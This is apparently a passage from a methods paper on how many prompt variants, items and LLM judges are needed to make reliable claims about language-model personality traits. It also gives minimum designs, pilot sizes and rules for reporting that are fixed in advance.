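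The MT-Bench ceiling of 0.798 means that σ²(*mj*) is about a quarter of σ²(*m*). If the same ratio held in a trait study, σ²(*mj*) would be 0.025 in the illustrative components. Ignoring the smaller judge terms, using one judge would then lower the G of a study with 8 variants and 10 items from 0.82 to 0.68. Three judges would raise it to 0.77, and three judges with 20 items would raise it to 0.81. Judges may disagree more or less about agreeableness than about the quality of an answer, so a researcher has to estimate σ²(*mj*) for the trait being studied.

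#### Choosing judges and asking them better questions

Averaging several judges reduces their errors as the formula predicts. When Anand formed panels of two and three judges at random, the median ratio of observed to predicted model × judge variance was 1.01. But the judges must be different models, because the same model reached through two providers gave almost the same ratings. Among five open models, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after Anand adjusted for their use of the scale. Three judges from one developer may therefore share most of their errors.

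The instructions given to judges can matter more than the number of judges. When Anand replaced a general rating instruction with MT-Bench's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and some reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Trait ratings have no reference answers, and more explicit rules do not always help. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Agreement was highest for sentiment, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between models. It was lowest, at 0.23, when the models were told to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text.

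Boustanifar and Mansouri found that, averaged over 13 measures, differences between the calls accounted for 34% of the variance in scores, differences between the scoring models for 33%, and the remaining variation across combinations of call and model for 32%. The average of all seven models' scores met the 0.80 threshold for ranking calls on ten measures, but met it for the level of the scores on only five. They used inexpensive models from late 2025 and report that newer ones agree more but not fully. A claim about score level, such as "this model's replies score above 4 for agreeableness", therefore needs a larger and more carefully described panel of scoring models than a claim about ranking.

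Asking judges which of two replies is better almost removed the ceiling in Anand's data, raising it to 0.986. In a trait study, judges would choose the more agreeable reply. This method doesn't measure the absolute level of a trait. Judges also favoured the reply they saw first by 8.6 percentage points on average, so a researcher has to present every pair in both orders. The sample was small, with 11 systems.

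Messing found that judges disagreed more when they chose between two political replies than when they rated them. This seems to conflict with Anand's result, but the two studies measured different kinds of disagreement. Judges may disagree about many individual pairs and still agree on which model wins more often, because disagreements about single items average out over a long test. Anand's ceiling depends only on the disagreements that remain after this averaging.

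Ratings can also come from people. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two trained human raters with seven language models on 120 essays by students of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. The study had only two human raters and 30 students, so it is limited evidence for any particular mix of the two.

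More judges make ratings more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Anand went from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges on a set of news summaries that experts had also rated, G rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Averaging does not remove a preference that the judges share. On the public question sets, the length of the replies explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems.

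### A minimum for each type of claim

The table gives a minimum design for questionnaire studies whose variance components resemble the illustrative ones. All objects in a comparison should answer the same items under the same prompt variants.

| Claim | Objects | Variants × items × replicates | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some models are more agreeable than others | 10 models | 8 × 20 × 1 | G of at least 0.80; for one pair, a gap larger than the minimum detectable difference, here 0.33 |
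| This model is highly agreeable | 1 model | 10 × 30 × 1 | A 95% interval entirely above the reference value, here the score ± 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning made this model more agreeable | 2 checkpoints | 8 × 20 × 1 | A 95% interval for the average change that excludes zero |
| This model plays its personas faithfully | 10 personas | 8 × 20 × 1 | G of at least 0.80 across personas, and every score close enough to its target |

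These designs are larger than the minimum needed to reach a G of 0.80, because estimates of σ²(*mv*) are imprecise. If the interaction were twice as large as in the illustrative components, 8 variants and 20 items would still give a G of 0.82, while 7 variants and 9 items would give 0.75. How much margin to allow is a matter of judgement.

Estimating a trait's level requires more items than estimating a difference, because item effects no longer cancel. With the recommended design, the illustrative model that scored 3.8 would have an interval of 3.54 to 4.06, just above the human average of 3.5. If the reference value is closer to the score, even 300 responses may not be enough to tell them apart.

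The smallest detectable change after fine-tuning is 0.33 points if wordings and items affect the two checkpoints independently. It falls to 0.25 if their effects on the two checkpoints correlate at 0.5. Both values apply to a single pair of checkpoints. A claim that a training method makes models more agreeable also needs several training runs, because the run is then another source of variance.

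The personas should be about as far apart as those the claim covers, since G rises with the distance between them. Researchers should judge how close to a target is close enough for the personas' intended use, and set that tolerance, such as half a point, before testing.

#### Pilot study and number of models

The invented variance components cannot replace a pilot. A reasonable pilot for comparing models uses five models, eight variants and ten items, with one response per cell, for a total of 400 responses. This gives 28 degrees of freedom for the model × variant interaction, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate. A pilot for a claim about a single model can test that model alone, but it needs more variants to reach the same precision.

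Messing recommends at least 30 items, three variants and five replicates for estimating variance components, because with that design the estimated prompt variance is off by less than 4% on average. With three variants, however, any one estimate is still imprecise and has a very wide interval.

The pilot should also repeat about a tenth of the cells, and researchers have to check that the repeated requests produce new responses. In Anand's study, the service relaying the requests initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the replicates, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Apart from these checks, one replicate is enough. Anand also found a single run optimal at every budget examined.

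The minimum of ten models comes from the uncertainty in G. With 8 variants and 20 items, the expected G is 0.87. Even if the error variance were known exactly, the 95% interval would be about 0.73 to 0.96 with ten models and 0.65 to 0.98 with five. Ten is a compromise because the interval narrows slowly as more models are added. A claim about one named pair does not need a precise G.

The case for using several variants is strong, because many experiments have found that models react differently to the same change of prompt. The choice of eight is less certain, because it depends on the size of σ²(*mv*), and there are few estimates of this component for personality questionnaires given to current models.

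#### Reversed items and a second method

Half the items should be reverse-worded, so that a general tendency to agree cancels out. The comparison of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues is good evidence for this. The researcher should also report separate averages for forward and reverse items.

Balanced items do not remove favourable self-descriptions, so any claim about how a model behaves needs a second method, such as rating its replies to ordinary requests. If LLMs judge the replies, there should be at least three judges from different developers, and people should check a sample of the ratings. The evidence for using several judges comes from ratings of quality and safety, and the minimum of three for traits is a judgement call.

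Comparing methods takes more models than producing a reliable ranking does. If questionnaire scores and ratings correlate at 0.60 across ten models, the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with no relationship. With 25 models, it runs from 0.27 to 0.80. Noise in either measure also limits the correlation. If the generalizability coefficient (G) is 0.87 for the questionnaire and 0.60 for the ratings, the highest expected correlation is √(0.87 × 0.60) = 0.72.

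With only one model or two checkpoints, the researcher cannot compute such a correlation but can predict the result of the second method. For example, if fine-tuning raised agreeableness, raters who do not know which checkpoint wrote each reply should rate the later checkpoint's replies as more agreeable. If they find no difference, the claim should cover self-reports only.

#### Rules fixed in advance

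A good design loses its value if the researcher chooses what to report after seeing the scores. Suppose a researcher tests eight wordings, with 10 items and 8 replicates each, and publishes only the highest average. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. In the illustrative components, the standard deviation between wordings is 0.31, so the published score would be 0.44 points too high on average. Messing applies the same formula to developers who submit many versions of a model to a leaderboard and publish only the best result.

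Before collecting the main data, the researcher should therefore write down the claim, the prompt set, how refusals will be scored, the reference value and the result that would count against the claim. For a claim about one model's trait level, the rule could require the interval for the core set of variants to lie above 3.5 and the average for the full set to exceed 3.5 as well. The researcher may use the pilot to choose the number of variants and items, but not to choose which variants to keep. No experiment shows that this list is sufficient, though the calculation above shows how much harm selective reporting could do.

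Researchers who cannot meet these minimums can still report that one model scored higher than another on a particular questionnaire with a particular template.
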